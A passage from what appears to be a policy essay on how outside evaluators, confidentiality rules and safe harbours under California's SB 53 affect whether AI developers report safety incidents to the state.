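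Outside evaluators are less independent than bank examiners, however. A bank can't choose its examiners, negotiate what they may look at, or dismiss them if it dislikes their findings. As Mission Local pointed out about the Hugging Face inquiry, outsiders could investigate only because OpenAI let them in, and OpenAI set the limits. Evaluators also lack the legal protection that employees have. The Institute for Law & AI found that SB 53 does not protect them from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation, so an evaluator who told the state about an unreported incident might lose access and the work that depended on it.

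Redactions and delays do less damage if the authority already has the full facts. A three-month delay before publication might reasonably give a developer time to fix an exploitable flaw, but the same delay in telling the authority would defeat the purpose of a 15-day reporting deadline. A law could let developers negotiate over what evaluators publish, but not over what evaluators tell the authority about an incident the developer should have reported.

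### Will closer checking make companies more guarded?

Engineers may speak less freely in front of an evaluator whose notes could be used in court, and a developer facing annual audits could put less in writing, as companies did after the Capital One ruling. After a harsh evaluation, the developer could also negotiate a narrower scope for the next one. The risk is greater when access is voluntary, because the developers that admit the most outsiders expose themselves to the most criticism.

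Evidence from environmental regulation gives some reason to think that observation and threats have different effects. Later research by Short and Toffel, described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that companies kept their promises to police themselves more because regulators were watching than because regulators threatened them. James Salzman, a law professor quoted in the same article, cautioned that there is also plenty of evidence that the threat of heavy penalties works. A regulator that inspects often and punishes only concealment or recklessness would combine observation with threats.

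How well these checks work also depends on the protections for companies that report. In the example with the employee and the auditor, the developer reported because silence would cost it $7.4 million, while confidentiality had cut the cost of reporting to $5 million. If reports were public, reporting would cost $50 million, and the developer would stay silent despite the auditor. Without the auditor, it would stay silent even with confidentiality, because silence would cost only $2.55 million.

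A safe harbour has to give more protection to a company that reports first than to one that waits for the auditor. But if a developer lost its protection as soon as an embedded evaluator found an incident, it would want to keep evaluators away from its riskiest work. A workable compromise might be for the evaluator to tell the developer what it has found, and to tell the state only if the developer has not reported by the legal deadline. The developer could then give evaluators wide access without losing its chance to report, but it could not rely on them to stay silent if it missed the deadline.
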